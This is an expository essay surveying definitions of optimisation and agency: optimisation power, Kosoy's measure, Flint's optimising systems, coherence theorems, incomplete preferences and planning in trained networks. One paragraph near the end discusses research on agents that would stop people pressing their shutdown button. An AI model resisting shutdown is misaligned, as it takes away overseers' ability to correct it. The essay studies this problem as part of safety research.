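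Suppose a room could be in any of 32 temperature bands, all equally likely without a thermostat, and the thermostat holds it in the band around 20 degrees. If temperatures closer to 20 are better, only one band in 32 is at least this good, so the thermostat exerts $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits of optimisation power. If it let the room drift into the next band, three bands would be at least as good (the target band and the two beside it, which tie), and the score would fall to about 3.4 bits.

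These numbers depend heavily on the baseline. On a mild day, the unheated room might be in the right band half the time, and the same thermostat would score 1 bit. On a night when the unheated room had a one in a thousand chance of being in that band, it would score about 10 bits. If we counted 64 equally likely bands instead of 32, the score would rise by 1 bit even though the room hadn't changed. The baseline also depends on whether we compare the thermostat with a heater that stays off, stays on or switches at random.

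*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the baseline as what an observer expects to happen if the system does nothing or takes some default action. A reader objected that working out this baseline is most of the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this difference already contains most of a theory of what is difficult.

Yudkowsky intended the score to depend on a baseline. It measures how surprised we would be by the outcome if no optimiser were around, so a high score is usually evidence that there is one. A reader of the essay pointed out an exception. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that there isn't one, even though the chance of getting such a good outcome by luck is only 1 in 1,024.

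A high score isn't enough to justify the intentional stance, either. Much as Orseau and colleagues did later, Yudkowsky requires that a description in terms of preferences improve predictions enough to justify its added complexity, and that no simpler description suffice. Talk of optimisation is useful when we can't predict a system's steps but can predict that it will reach a narrow range of outcomes, as with a strong chess program.

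Optimisation power measures results, not effort. If one button produces a perfect world and the button beside it produces a taco, pressing the first scores vastly higher, though it is no harder. Yudkowsky accepts this and treats effort as a separate, messier question that depends on whose effort is being measured. For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue solved their problem once, while Deep Blue had to find good moves in every game.

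The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring utility relative to the worst outcome and calculating what share of the expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, reaching the best one scores 0.93 bits. Adding a fourth outcome worth −1,000 with zero probability raises the score to 1.58 bits. This is unsatisfactory because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score, and the essay doesn't offer a better measure.

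### Comparing policies instead of outcomes

Kosoy's measure applies the same idea to policies. It asks how rarely a random policy would do as well as the system's own, and subtracts the cost of describing what the system wants and believes. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives several versions, of which this is the closest to optimisation power:

$$g'(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi}[U]\right]} - K(U,M)\right)$$

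Here $\pi$ is the system's policy and $U$ is a candidate utility function. $M$ is a universal computer that determines the beliefs $\zeta_M$, under which an environment is more probable if a short program for $M$ can generate it. The random policies $\pi'$ come from a distribution $\xi$ that also favours policies with short programs. $K(U,M)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $U$ and $M$ together. The formula takes the highest score over all possible goals and beliefs.

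Suppose that a goal and set of beliefs take 200 bits to describe, and only one random policy in $2^{500}$ would do as well by that standard. The system then scores at least 500 − 200 = 300. A contrived goal could instead reward doing exactly what the system does. Only the system's own policy achieves this goal perfectly, and the chance of drawing that policy at random is roughly 2 to the power of minus its description length. But the goal takes about as long to describe as the policy, so the two terms cancel and the score is near zero. Trivial goals like this one, which make every deterministic system look optimal, therefore don't produce a high score. The measure also allows a system to be wrong about the world, because expected utility depends on the system's beliefs and not on what actually happens.

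Kosoy slightly prefers another version, which replaces the random draw with the simplest policy that does at least as well:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi' \,:\, \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M \pi}[U]} K(\pi') - K(U,M)\right)$$

It is an open question whether the two versions always agree to within a constant. Kosoy lists some reassuring properties of $g$. Changing the computer that measures description length shifts the score by at most a constant. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward, has an infinite score. No computable policy can score much more than its description length, so one can read $g$ as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The rock and the thermostat have very short descriptions, so their scores are low. A large network with frozen weights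 could score high if its behaviour is much more complicated than the goal it serves.

The chess program scores surprisingly low because $K$ measures the length of a program but not its running time. A short program that searches every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, though it would take far longer than the age of the universe. Since this program does at least as well as any real one, the minimum in the formula is small, and every chess program scores low for the goal of winning. Kosoy acknowledges that $g$ inherits AIXI's problems, including its disregard for computing resources, and expects to replace $K$ with a more realistic measure of complexity.

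Anyone using $g$ must also know which part of the world has the policy. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), by Kosoy and Appel, offers a theory of which computations the universe is running, and a score similar to $g$ for an agent's source code. Kosoy hopes that combining this theory with $g$ will produce an "agent detector", which would take a hypothesis about the universe and return the agents in it. Such a detector would be ideal for the sealed box, but so far it is only a plan.

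### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to evolve toward a small *target set* of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite perturbations along the way. Flint applies this definition to the system as a whole, without assuming that one part acts on another. He considers whether the system would still reach the target set if someone interfered, rather than how improbable the final state is, as Yudkowsky does.

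One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It keeps an estimate $x$ and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function $(x^2 - 2)^2$, whose slope is $4x(x^2 - 2)$:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \cdot 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

From a first guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, then about 1.008, and so on up to 1.414. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the estimate drops to 2.916, then keeps falling toward 1.414, the same answer as before. Software rarely recovers from a change like this. Overwriting an important variable in a running web server would probably crash it or make it return the wrong page.

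The basin is smaller than the one Flint describes, which includes every number the variable can hold. Starting points between 0 and about 15.9 lead to the right answer. From a negative number, the program heads for −1.414 instead, and from 0, where the slope is zero, it stops at once. From 100, the first step lands near −3,900, the next lands in the hundreds of millions, and the estimate soon becomes too large for the computer to store. This doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint stresses elsewhere that every basin has an edge and describes a system that crosses it as dying.

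A program that solved $x^2 = 2$ algebraically in one step would have no running estimate to overwrite and would get the same answer without recovering from anything. The definition therefore depends on how a process unfolds, not on what problem it solves.

The ball in the valley is an optimising system too, with the whole valley as its basin and the low points as its target set. But a barrier across the slope would stop it, and it wouldn't roll if someone carved it into a cube. With a robot added whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the combined system can reach the target despite many more kinds of interference, because the robot can, for example, lift the ball over the barrier. The combined system is also more fragile in a new way, because one wrong bit in the robot's memory could disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling. Flipping the sign of a few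 calculations might make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead.

Flint uses three quantities to describe such differences:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb, and how large they can be. The robot adds a lot of it.
- *Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into a part that does the optimising and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides easily.
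- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust. A few altered memory cells can do this to the robot, but no comparable change makes a ball roll somewhere else.

The tree is robust without being dualistic. Flint imagines one in a sealed space 100 metres on each side, with soil and air. Almost all arrangements of the atoms in that space are a uniform haze, and only a tiny fraction contain a living tree. From any arrangement in that fraction, including one with just a seed in the ground, the atoms tend toward arrangements that contain a fully grown tree. Cutting off branches changes which of those final arrangements the tree reaches. Even if someone cuts through the trunk, the tree may sprout a new one, and no machine in 2020 could recover from that much damage.

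Flint concludes that the tree doesn't divide into an optimiser and something it optimises. The tree's DNA can't do the optimising alone, because it does nothing without the cell around it and the roots and leaves that supply the cell. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't one of the things in the sealed space that make this tree grow. To make the tree grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once, so Flint rates its retargetability between the ball's and the robot's.

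The thermostat looks more like the robot than the tree on these measures. It holds its target temperature when someone opens a window, it is clearly separate from the room, and a slight turn of the dial gives it a new target. Retargetability is a poor test of agency by itself, because the thermostat is easy to retarget and most people would still rank the tree above it, or at least not below.

### The bottle cap

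Many definitions of optimisation are variations on the idea that a system optimises for something if there is more of that thing than there would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, gave a bottle cap as a counterexample. By this definition the cap optimises for water in the bottle, because without the cap there would be less water there, but it is only a rigid object.

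Optimisation power alone gives the bottle cap a very high score. If each water molecule could be anywhere in a 50-cubic-metre room with equal probability, keeping one in a half-litre bottle would count as almost 17 bits of optimisation, and there are more than $10^{25}$ molecules. Yudkowsky's further condition rules the cap out, because "a rigid stopper" is a simpler description that doesn't mention preferences. Kosoy's measure gives the cap a score near zero because it only ever does one thing, which takes very few bits to describe.

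Yudkowsky's condition doesn't obviously exclude Filan's other example, a person's liver, which is complicated and for which no short mechanical description is available. If the liver behaved in almost any other way, the person would die and earn nothing, but it would be absurd to conclude that the liver is optimising for a high bank balance. Kosoy's measure might even give the liver a fairly high score, if its responses to the blood are much more complicated than the goal of keeping someone alive.

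Flint excludes the bottle cap for two reasons. The water starts and ends inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. And if someone moves a water molecule outside, nothing brings it back. The second reason seems more important, because we could always define a larger basin that includes water anywhere in the room. A dehumidifier, which collects spilled water from the air and returns it to its tank, would pass the test that the cap fails. The rock fails for the same reasons as the cap.

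Flint refuses to say whether the liver is the optimiser. A person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. Asking which part is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This response is reasonable, but it gives up on part of what a definition of agency was supposed to do, which is to identify the agent within a larger system.

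Filan later found counterexamples in the other direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of responsibility, in which someone chooses to do something that would have happened anyway. If a second thermostat would take over when the first one failed, removing the first would make no difference to the temperature. By the old definition, the first thermostat therefore isn't optimising, although it does exactly what it did before anyone installed the spare. Flint's definition avoids this problem because it applies to the room and both thermostats together.

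### Too many attractors

In the mathematics of how systems change over time, an *attractor* is a set of states that a system tends toward from many starting points. Flint says that the concept of an optimising system is very close to this. In a review of the essay, Kosoy went further and argued that the clause about perturbations adds nothing, because a system that is pushed but stays inside the basin simply restarts from another point in it, and by definition will still head for the target.

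Attractors are very common. The temperature of a metal bar evens out however someone heats it, and a black hole in the middle of a galaxy gradually swallows what comes near it. When a reader raised the black hole, Flint agreed that it counts, compared it to a ball rolling downhill, and accepted that the definition isn't yet a good definition of agency. *Defining optimization*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, also accepts that attractors are optimisers, if boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class within them. It says that agents differ because they are "trying" to make the relevant changes, but "trying" itself needs a definition.

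Kosoy proposes that agency is optimisation plus learning. An agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds toward an outcome, without knowing in advance which one it is in. A ball rolls to the bottom of whatever valley it is in, but if the target were on a hilltop, the ball could not learn that. Kosoy argues that without the learning condition, the study of dangerous optimisation would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different solutions from AI. This seems right as a criticism of using Flint's concept to define the risks of AI. But Kosoy's definition of agency is demanding, since it excludes the thermostat and probably many simple animals whose behaviour is fixed at birth.

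### Small in which variables?

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but doesn't say how to measure the two. Suppose we add a 64-bit scratch variable to the square-root program and set it to zero at every step. The variable can start with any of $2^{64}$ values and always ends at zero. The basin is now $2^{64}$ times as large and the target set is the same size, although the program has done nothing difficult.

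The second law of thermodynamics makes the problem deeper. In a closed system, entropy doesn't decrease, so the atoms as a whole don't end up in a smaller set of arrangements than they started in. When the ball settles at the bottom, its energy turns into heat, and the slightly warmer ground can be arranged in at least as many ways as there were places for the ball to start. The target set is small only if we look at the ball's position and ignore the heat.

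Yudkowsky had already described this trade. In his example, a switch determines whether the world survives, and it is equally likely to be in either position. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and that entropy has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon that flies off into space. We care about the switch and not the photon, so from our point of view the world has become more orderly. If we cared equally about every detail of the universe, optimisation would be impossible. Whether a physical system optimises therefore depends on which variables someone chooses to track, so a definition that initially left out the observer turns out to need one.

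Flint does address another consequence of the second law, which is that everything in a sealed chamber eventually runs down. The tree will die and decay, so strictly speaking no closed system stays in its target set forever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only whether the system reaches its target by some time $T$. Dovetail similarly suggests treating optimisation as a temporary property of a system's path. Neither suggestion measures the size of the target set. Dovetail does this by adding a probability measure over the states and counting bits of surprise. This again requires a baseline, as in Yudkowsky's definition, and raises the same question of where the baseline comes from.

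### Targets without an end

A fixed target set also fits some goals badly. Flint notes that a person who wants to make money has a direction to go in but no final bank balance to reach, and the same is true of many firms. *Order-theoretic optimization*, also from Dovetail, replaces the target set with an ordering of all the states, so that a system optimises when its path climbs the ordering. This allows for open-ended goals, but it makes the definition easier to satisfy by accident, because someone can write down an ordering that fits whatever path a system takes. Flint raised this worry in reply to readers who preferred an ordering, and thought it important for the definition to pick out systems that return to their course after a disturbance.

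An ordering is also not enough for a system that has to choose under uncertainty. In a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Alex Altair of Dovetail gave the example of five states ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action leads to B with probability 30% and D with probability 70%, while another leads to A with probability 40% and E with probability 60%. The ranking doesn't determine which action is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected value of 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second action's expected value is higher by 0.6, although the ranking hasn't changed. The rolling ball never has to make this choice. Altair uses this to distinguish agents from optimisation in general, because agents need a utility function to choose between gambles.

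## Agents as maximisers of expected utility

Altair's point about gambles rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It gives the exact conditions under which a utility function captures all of a system's choices between gambles. A gamble, or *lottery*, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

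- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, whatever Z is. The same goes for any other odds.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the odds of X are high enough, and worse than Y when they are low enough.

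An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$X \succ Y \iff \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i) > \sum_i q_i \, u(x_i)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that X and Y give to the outcome $x_i$.

The utilities come from the person's preferences between gambles. Suppose someone likes onion pizza best, pineapple next and mushroom least. We can give onion a utility of 1 and mushroom 0. By continuity, some gamble between onion and mushroom is exactly as good as a certain pineapple pizza. If that gamble has a 70% chance of onion, pineapple gets 0.7. By independence, we can replace pineapple with this gamble inside any larger lottery. Every lottery then reduces to a gamble between onion and mushroom, and the person picks the one with the highest chance of onion. The utilities would describe the same choices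 if we doubled them all or added a million to each.

The theorem shows only that if a system satisfies the axioms, one number per outcome is enough to predict its choices among infinitely many lotteries. It doesn't prove that any real system satisfies them, or that a system that does has those numbers stored inside it. Exploitation and waste don't appear in the theorem either, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

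### A cent a lap

The usual reason for expecting systems to satisfy the axioms is that breaking them leaves them worse off. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utilities fit these preferences, since onion's utility would have to be higher than itself. This person has a slice of mushroom pizza, pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, then accepts a free swap for onion and another for mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and one cent less, and repeating these trades 500 times would lose them $5.

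This *money pump* works only on people who don't look ahead. Someone who foresaw all three offers would see that accepting the onion leads back to mushroom, so they would stop at pineapple, having paid a cent for a slice they prefer. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, therefore counts an argument as a money pump only if it works on people who know in advance what decisions they will face.

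An agent can also waste resources when no one is exploiting it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, then moving the money would save more people. To rule out such improvements, the administrator has to act as if there were a fixed price per life, say $500,000, accepting every option that costs less per life and rejecting every option that costs more. The administrator may do this without ever thinking of a price, and may find the idea repugnant. The rule is only approximately true, because some options are too big for the remaining budget.

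Thornley traces the general form of this *coherence argument* to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Unless a system acts as if it maximises expected utility, it will sometimes follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another one available to it. Sufficiently capable systems won't do that, so they will act as if they maximise expected utility. If this is right, defining agents as expected utility maximisers has the advantage of covering every sufficiently capable system. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that competition may have the same effect even if nobody designs agents to behave this way, since agents that pay to trade in circles end up poorer than their rivals.

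Firms are an awkward case for this argument. The philosopher Adam Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote. If three directors rank three plans as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the board's preferences are cyclic, like the pizza eater's. Such firms survive in highly competitive markets, presumably because outsiders rarely get the chance to exploit the cycle. Fraud is easier than exploiting a cycle, and it also works on victims with consistent preferences.

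Maximising expected utility can also require too much computation. With four actions available at each step, there are more than a trillion possible sequences of 20 steps, and *Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unlimited computing a serious drawback of the theory. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that people couldn't spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much smarter than they are, so it would look coherent to them. That seems plausible for mistakes in planning, but it means that whether a machine counts as coherent depends partly on who is observing it.

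### The robot that only twitches

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion of the coherence argument is empty, even if capable systems do avoid waste. Take any policy $\pi$, and let utility depend on the whole history of what the system has observed and done. At each step, with history $h$ and action $a$, set

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

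and add up the steps. A robot that does nothing but twitch in a fixed pattern for 1,000 steps scores 1,000 by its own version of this function, and anything else it could have done would score at most 999. The robot therefore maximises its expected utility perfectly. If a robot could prolong its run by deviating once, that might earn it more in total, but we can close this loophole by giving zero for every step after the first deviation. If a random number generator drives the motors, we can give a utility of 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to all others.

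Nobody can money-pump this robot, because it wouldn't pay for anything. The pizza eater isn't being money-pumped either if their preferences are about histories. "Mushroom at noon" and "mushroom at five past, after three swaps and paying one cent" are then different outcomes, and no axiom forbids preferring the second. Since nobody faces exactly the same option twice, behaviour alone can't prove that anyone's preferences are circular.

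Shah concluded that the theorems don't show that capable systems have goals. A twitching robot could even contain an excellent world model, as long as the model had no effect on its motors. Shah agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that is because of what people choose to build, which the theorems don't cover. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah, though he later lost confidence in the essay's definitions.

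### Limiting what utility can be about

One reply is to fix in advance what utility can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, assumes that utility depends only on the state of the world at some final time. Suppose a robot can move between any two of three rooms at each step but always stays where it is. If its policy is optimal when it starts in room A, ending in A must be at least as good as ending in B or C. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so the policy is optimal from every room only if all three rooms are equally good. The same is true of a robot that twitches on the spot.

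Under the theorem, a policy fails in this way exactly when its inconsistent choices, chained together, link all the final states. This test is easy to pass. A robot that wavers between A and B but reliably avoids C passes, because it could value A and B equally and C less. A rock also passes if staying put is its only option, because its only possible policy is then optimal. The proof applies only when the system knows its current state and each action has a single possible result.

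Wentworth and Lorell think that people who object that every system maximises something have usually misunderstood coherence, which is about utility over specific things. They make an exception for Shah, who knew this and was making a different point. Shah's answer to this kind of reply is that someone still has to explain why a system would have preferences over states. That is a fair criticism of the coherence argument, which was supposed to show that capable systems have goals without assuming it. It is a weaker objection to a definition of agency, which can simply include the restriction to specific things.

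However, restricting utility to states works only if the states leave out enough detail. A complete physical description of a room includes traces of the robot's past actions, such as its memory and the scuff marks on the floor, so utility over such descriptions could again reward the robot for having done exactly what it did. The restriction also excludes anyone who cares about keeping a promise regardless of what follows, which raises the question of whether agents have to be consequentialists. Kosoy's penalty for complicated goals avoids having to choose the states.

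Another way to restrict utility is to require that it depend on resources and increase with them. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat then gives an exact test of whether choices fit such a utility function, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this test on AI models. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. Each time, it spends the full $10, although the basket it chooses the other time would cost only $8. If more fruit is always better, each basket would need a higher utility than the other, so no utility function fits both choices. Afriat proved that some utility function fits a set of choices like these if and only if they contain no such contradiction, either directly between two choices or through a longer chain of them.

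*Revealed Rationality* describes a similar test for expected utility, in which the model chooses between portfolios whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. These tests check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so nobody needs to know the right answers. A system that spent its money at random would soon fail them. The tests don't apply to the twitching robot, because it doesn't buy anything.

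Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but argues that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect advanced AI to become more goal-directed, even though they don't guarantee it. Developers train many systems by scoring their results, which tends to remove habits like running in circles and is unlikely to produce a system whose ultimate goal is to run in circles. But AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that pressure toward coherence applies only to things that have preferences. It could make a wasteful shopper more consistent, but it would not affect a twitching robot that has no preferences.

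### Preferences with gaps

Another objection is that an agent's preferences may be incomplete. Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have a *preferential gap*. Such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents the person's preferences. The function would have to assign the egg and the album equal utility, since the person prefers neither. But then the egg plus a dollar would have higher utility than the album, even though the person doesn't prefer it to the album.

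Thornley argues that people with gaps in their preferences can avoid money pumps by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Suppose someone owns the egg and a dollar, and has no preference between that pair and the album. They could swap the pair for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But they don't have to make the second swap, and the rule forbids it because the egg alone is worse than the egg with the dollar, which they have already turned down. If their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades and their own later choices, the rule never makes them act against a preference. It also protects them from every money pump that targets their gaps.

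Even so, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents can gain by closing gaps in their preferences. In *Why not subagents* (2023), they imagine ordering a pizza together, where either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth ranks anchovy below both and Lorell ranks it above both. Wentworth therefore vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

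Suppose that in a year Wentworth would veto 20 swaps and Lorell 40. They could agree that Wentworth will give up all these vetoes and Lorell a random half. They would then eat about as much anchovy as before, but 20 mushroom pizzas would become pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever preferences have gaps of this kind, some random way of filling them in satisfies the original preferences better, so the process stops only when a utility function fits the preferences.

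Thornley objects that this applies only to agents that use a short-sighted veto rule. Wentworth and Lorell themselves find it odd that the pizza eaters ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), by Sami Petersen, proves that agents with a more careful rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain, and that they keep the gaps in their preferences. Under this rule, the agent looks ahead at the plans that are acceptable to it now and drops any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point.

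Agents with incomplete preferences may not keep them in practice. After enough choices, an agent that has to remember what it turned down might behave just like one with complete preferences, which is called *trammelling*. Petersen proved that if no new options appear, none of the gaps in the agent's preferences close, and that if new ones do appear, the number of options the agent can't compare limits how far trammelling can go.

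Petersen's example is a mule that can't compare hay with water, so it picks one arbitrarily and walks toward it. Once it is moving, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have gone the other way. A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this merely moves all the trammelling to the start. That seems right about a single walk, since a mule that has picked hay then acts exactly as if it preferred hay. We could still detect that its preferences are incomplete by repeating the experiment with slightly more hay and finding that the mule is no more likely to choose it.

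Incomplete preferences have other drawbacks. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, proves that if an agent's preferences have gaps across a rich enough range of outcomes, the independence axiom conflicts with another plausible principle, negative dominance, on which one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. Someone who accepts such gaps therefore has to give up either independence or negative dominance, although neither choice exposes them to a sure loss.

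Some researchers want AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. An agent with a preference gap between the pressed and unpressed outcomes has no such preference to act on. Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the technical solutions proposed so far greatly reduce performance. If so, competition may favour systems with complete preferences, even though gaps don't expose agents to money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving up continuity as well as completeness, so that some outcomes could matter infinitely more than others.

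Violating continuity doesn't cause a sure loss either, as Bales notes. An agent that violates it might pay a cent to avoid a one in a billion chance of disaster, and the same cent to avoid a chance a billion times smaller. This may be unwise, but each payment buys something the agent wants. The claim that only expected utility maximisers avoid sure losses is therefore false, or at least unproven. Money pumps give good reason to accept a much weaker conclusion, that we should expect capable systems not to have circular preferences over things they care about.

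### A thermostat with consistent tastes

Coherence is most useful for defining agency as a test applied after someone has decided what the outcomes are. An experimenter offers a system many different choices and checks whether a single utility function over those outcomes fits them all. *Utility Engineering* (2025) does this with language models, treating completeness, transitivity and expected utility as properties to measure. Such experiments have to include slightly improved versions of the options, because a model that must pick one of two answers will do so whether or not it has a preference. The results can be a matter of degree, since a utility function may fit most of a system's choices but not all.

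The thermostat passes this test easily. Suppose the outcomes are temperatures, and that on a cold day the room warms by one degree an hour with the heater on and cools by one degree an hour with it off. At 18 degrees the thermostat chooses 19 over 17, and at 22 it chooses 21 over 23. A utility function that falls with distance from 20 fits all its choices. The thermostat never has to choose between gambles, so the independence and continuity axioms don't constrain it, and because it has only two options at a time, there are few ways for its choices to be inconsistent.

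The same switch connected to an air conditioner also passes the coherence test. On a hot day, it cools a room at 18 degrees to 17 and lets a room at 22 warm up to 23. These choices are just as consistent and maximise a utility function that rises with distance from 20. The test therefore can't distinguish the working thermostat from the miswired one.

A house with a heater that runs below 22 degrees and an air conditioner that runs above 18 is incoherent as a whole, although each device is coherent on its own. At 20 degrees both run, and if they are equally powerful, they use electricity all day to keep the room at the temperature it already had.

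## Agents as systems that plan

A coherence test can't distinguish a thermostat from a chess program, because it is based only on their choices, and both choose consistently. But the chess program, unlike the thermostat, compares its options before it moves. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used this difference to define an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents.

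A bottle cap does not search, because it runs no algorithm, but its designer did search by considering various objects that might keep water in a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate what something is optimised to do (its purpose) from what it optimises for (its goal). The cap has only a purpose, as does a rock that a plumber picked from a beach to block a pipe. Plants have no goals either on this view, because they follow rules of thumb that evolution selected. Human brains do search, which is how people can do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers or deciding not to have children.

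The chess program is an optimiser, but the table of moves that could replace it is not. Flint's square-root program also qualifies, because it uses the same method as the learning algorithms that Hubinger and colleagues count as optimisers. It meets the definition even though it affects nothing outside the computer, while a guided missile that steers by a formula fails it. Searching is therefore not enough to make something an agent in any ordinary sense. The options being searched must also be courses of action, as they are when a system plans.

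Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with trained networks. A training algorithm searches for weights that do well on some measure, and the network it finds might itself be an optimiser with a different objective. In their example, a system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its internal objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and in those mazes both lead to the same moves. They lead to different moves only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. But if the system does search, it already scores its plans by a particular objective, even before anyone builds the second maze.

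This avoids the problem with Shah's twitching robot, because the robot doesn't contain the function it supposedly maximises or use it to choose anything. However, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

### Looking for search in trained networks

Applying the definition to a network means finding the options, the scores and the comparison in its weights and activations. The best-studied case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error. Earlier researchers had trained small classifiers to extract the network's plans, and suggested that it searches from both the boxes and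 the targets. The 2025 paper reads the plan directly from specific groups of activations and traces how the weights build it over time. The results held for four other independently trained networks.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar finding for Leela Chess Zero, a chess network whose activations represent good moves up to three half-moves ahead. The evidence for language models is more limited. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as some evidence that the model tries out alternatives before it writes, over a single line. That is enough to show that a system trained to predict the next word can look more than one word ahead.

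However, a network can hold a plan without having searched for it. Leela might recognise a promising sequence of moves from its pattern, much as a strong human player does at a glance. A network may also contain information about the future that doesn't affect what it does. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests language models with a classifier that extracts information about later text, and separately swaps activations between runs to find the places in the network that drive the output. In all three model families it covers, information that the classifier could extract appeared as the models grew. Whether swapping activations revealed places that drove the output depended on the particular size and design of the model, and strong classifier results didn't guarantee it. Of these networks, the Sokoban player comes closest to satisfying Hubinger's definition, because researchers have traced the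 process that produces its plans.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, wrote *Selection vs Control* (2019) partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues. Demski argues that people use "optimisation" for two different things. A *selection* process can try any of the options and get feedback on each, and is judged only by its final output. For example, a shopper can try on ten pairs of shoes and buy the best. A *control* process follows one path, and everything it does along the way counts. For example, a driver on an icy road can't try ten ways of taking a bend before choosing one.

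This partly explains why optimisation power is hard to measure. Choosing shoes involves a list of options with a score for each, so picking the best of ten is worth $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. Only one outcome of the drive happens, so someone has to decide what the alternatives would have been. The thermostat's score varied so much with the assumed baseline because the thermostat is a controller.

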